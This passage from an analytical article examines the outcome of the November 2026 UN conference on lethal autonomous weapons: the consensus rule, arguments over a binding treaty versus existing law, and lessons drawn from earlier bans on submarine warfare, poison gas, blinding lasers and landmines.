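| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | Instrument whose legal nature stays open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. The experts are to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate". The experts will again work by consensus, so a single government can block a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028, as it could have in 2026.

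Reports differ on who prevented negotiations. Stanciuc (2026) names Russia in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, while Khaama Press, citing Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel. Under a consensus rule, any one of them could have blocked negotiations. The conference also couldn't agree on its agenda or its rules of procedure.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the way to a binding instrument was still open, according to Anews. Brazil's ambassador complained that "diplomats are very slow," according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The new mandate goes further than the old one because the experts now have to write an instrument and not just its elements. But they have 20 meeting days to do it, compared with 30 for the elements.

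Supporters of a treaty have a majority. In September, 76 states wanted negotiations on binding rules. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of its 128 members can call a conference on a new protocol, a route that Stop Killer Robots (2026) has promoted and Panama has suggested exploring. The same article requires that conference to adopt the protocol in the way states adopted the CCW itself, which was by consensus. A majority could therefore start negotiations against Russia's wishes, but Russia could still block the protocol's adoption.

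States could avoid the veto by negotiating elsewhere, for example under the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons this way, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

### A new treaty or existing law

The case against a treaty begins with existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks and attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon. The United States argued in its November paper that nobody has shown a need for more. It also argued that governments can apply a non-binding document at once and revise it as the technology changes, whereas a treaty must first be ratified. It added that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians when used well. An American spokesperson quoted by Breaking Defense (2023) had earlier warned that negotiations would probably fail while states disagreed so deeply about the purpose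 of the talks.

The claim about civilians is still a prediction. The strongest of these arguments is the one for flexibility, because a treaty written around the software of 2015 would fit the drones of 2026 badly. But most of the limits that matter don't depend on the software. A cap on the number of munitions or the hours they may fly will make as much sense in ten years as it does now.

Supporters of a treaty reply that existing law leaves too much to each government's interpretation. Austria's delegate warned in September of many different national approaches. Armies may disagree, for example, about whether a commander who switches on a drone for two days has judged every attack it makes, and each can sincerely claim to obey the law. A treaty could settle the question, and would be harder to drop than a directive that a minister can rewrite.

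Existing law also does little to prevent escalation. In Scharre's example, a drone destroys an enemy radar during a crisis. The rules on targeting don't prohibit this, because the radar is a military object and the strike may harm no civilians. The UN Charter restricts when governments may use force, but not where they station their swarms. Even if a protocol made the elements binding word for word, it would mainly protect civilians in war, and two navies could comply with it fully while their drones unintentionally started a flash war. An incidents agreement between rivals would do more to reduce that danger, and it would need far fewer than 128 signatures.

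The hardest objection for supporters to answer is that a treaty binds only the countries that join. 日本時事新聞 makes this point for Japan, whose neighbours Russia, China and North Korea all withheld their support in October. In the payoff table, Japan would be choosing restraint with good reason to expect the others to automate. A treaty could still influence countries that stay out, by making the weapons embarrassing to use and harder to sell, but Japan couldn't count on that.

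### What happened to earlier bans

Governments have banned weapons before, with very mixed results.

| Limit | What armies gave up | Could others see a breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines must save crews before sinking merchant ships (1936) | A submarine's main advantage | Yes | Collapsed in the Second World War |
| No use of poison gas (1925) | Some advantage, which retaliation would cancel | Yes | Mostly held between the main armies in Europe |
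| No lasers designed to blind (1995) | Little | Usually | Has held |
| No anti-personnel mines (1997) | A cheap defence | Yes, though often late | Held widely, now weakening |

Campaigners often cite the ban on blinding lasers because states agreed to it before any army had come to rely on the weapon. According to 日本時事新聞, 111 states belong to the protocol that contains the ban. It forbids only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies kept their rangefinders and other lasers and lost almost nothing they wanted.

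The submarine rule was much harder to follow, because a submarine that surfaced to get a merchant ship's crew to safety gave away its position and could be rammed or shot at. On the day Britain entered the war, a German submarine broke the rule by sinking a liner without warning. The United States, which had also accepted the rule, ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor. Everybody could see the breaches, but the rule still failed, because a side that was the only one keeping it would have been at too great a disadvantage.

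Both sides held large stocks of gas, and each expected the other to retaliate with it. Retaliation can enforce a limit this way only if the victim knows the limit has been broken. A soldier can recognise a gas attack, but when a drone attacks, he can't tell whether a person or a program chose to send it.

The treaty on anti-personnel mines shows how much states can achieve without the major powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the members destroyed more than 55 million mines, and recorded casualties had fallen by more than half by 2013, though the end of several wars also helped. For more than a decade, membership demanded little of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine, they feared an invasion themselves, and in 2025 they began to leave the treaty. Ukraine announced that it was pulling out too.

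Few of the conditions that helped the ban on blinding lasers apply to autonomous weapons as a whole. Armed forces already use autonomous weapons for missile defence and badly want them wherever there is jamming, and breaches of a ban would be hard to detect. Limits on some particular uses have better prospects. Navies don't need weapons designed to hunt people to stop missiles, and Ukraine doesn't need them to destroy tanks, so armed forces would lose less by giving them up. They would still lose something, because infantry make up a large share of the targets in Ukraine. A drone that recognises vehicles also needs only new software to recognise soldiers.

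The treaty's supporters have a slight, temporary advantage. Drones that pick their own targets are still uncommon at the front, so most armies could renounce some uses without scrapping much. The experts' next session begins on 1 March 2027, and their report is due in 2028. By then, armies may rely on such drones.
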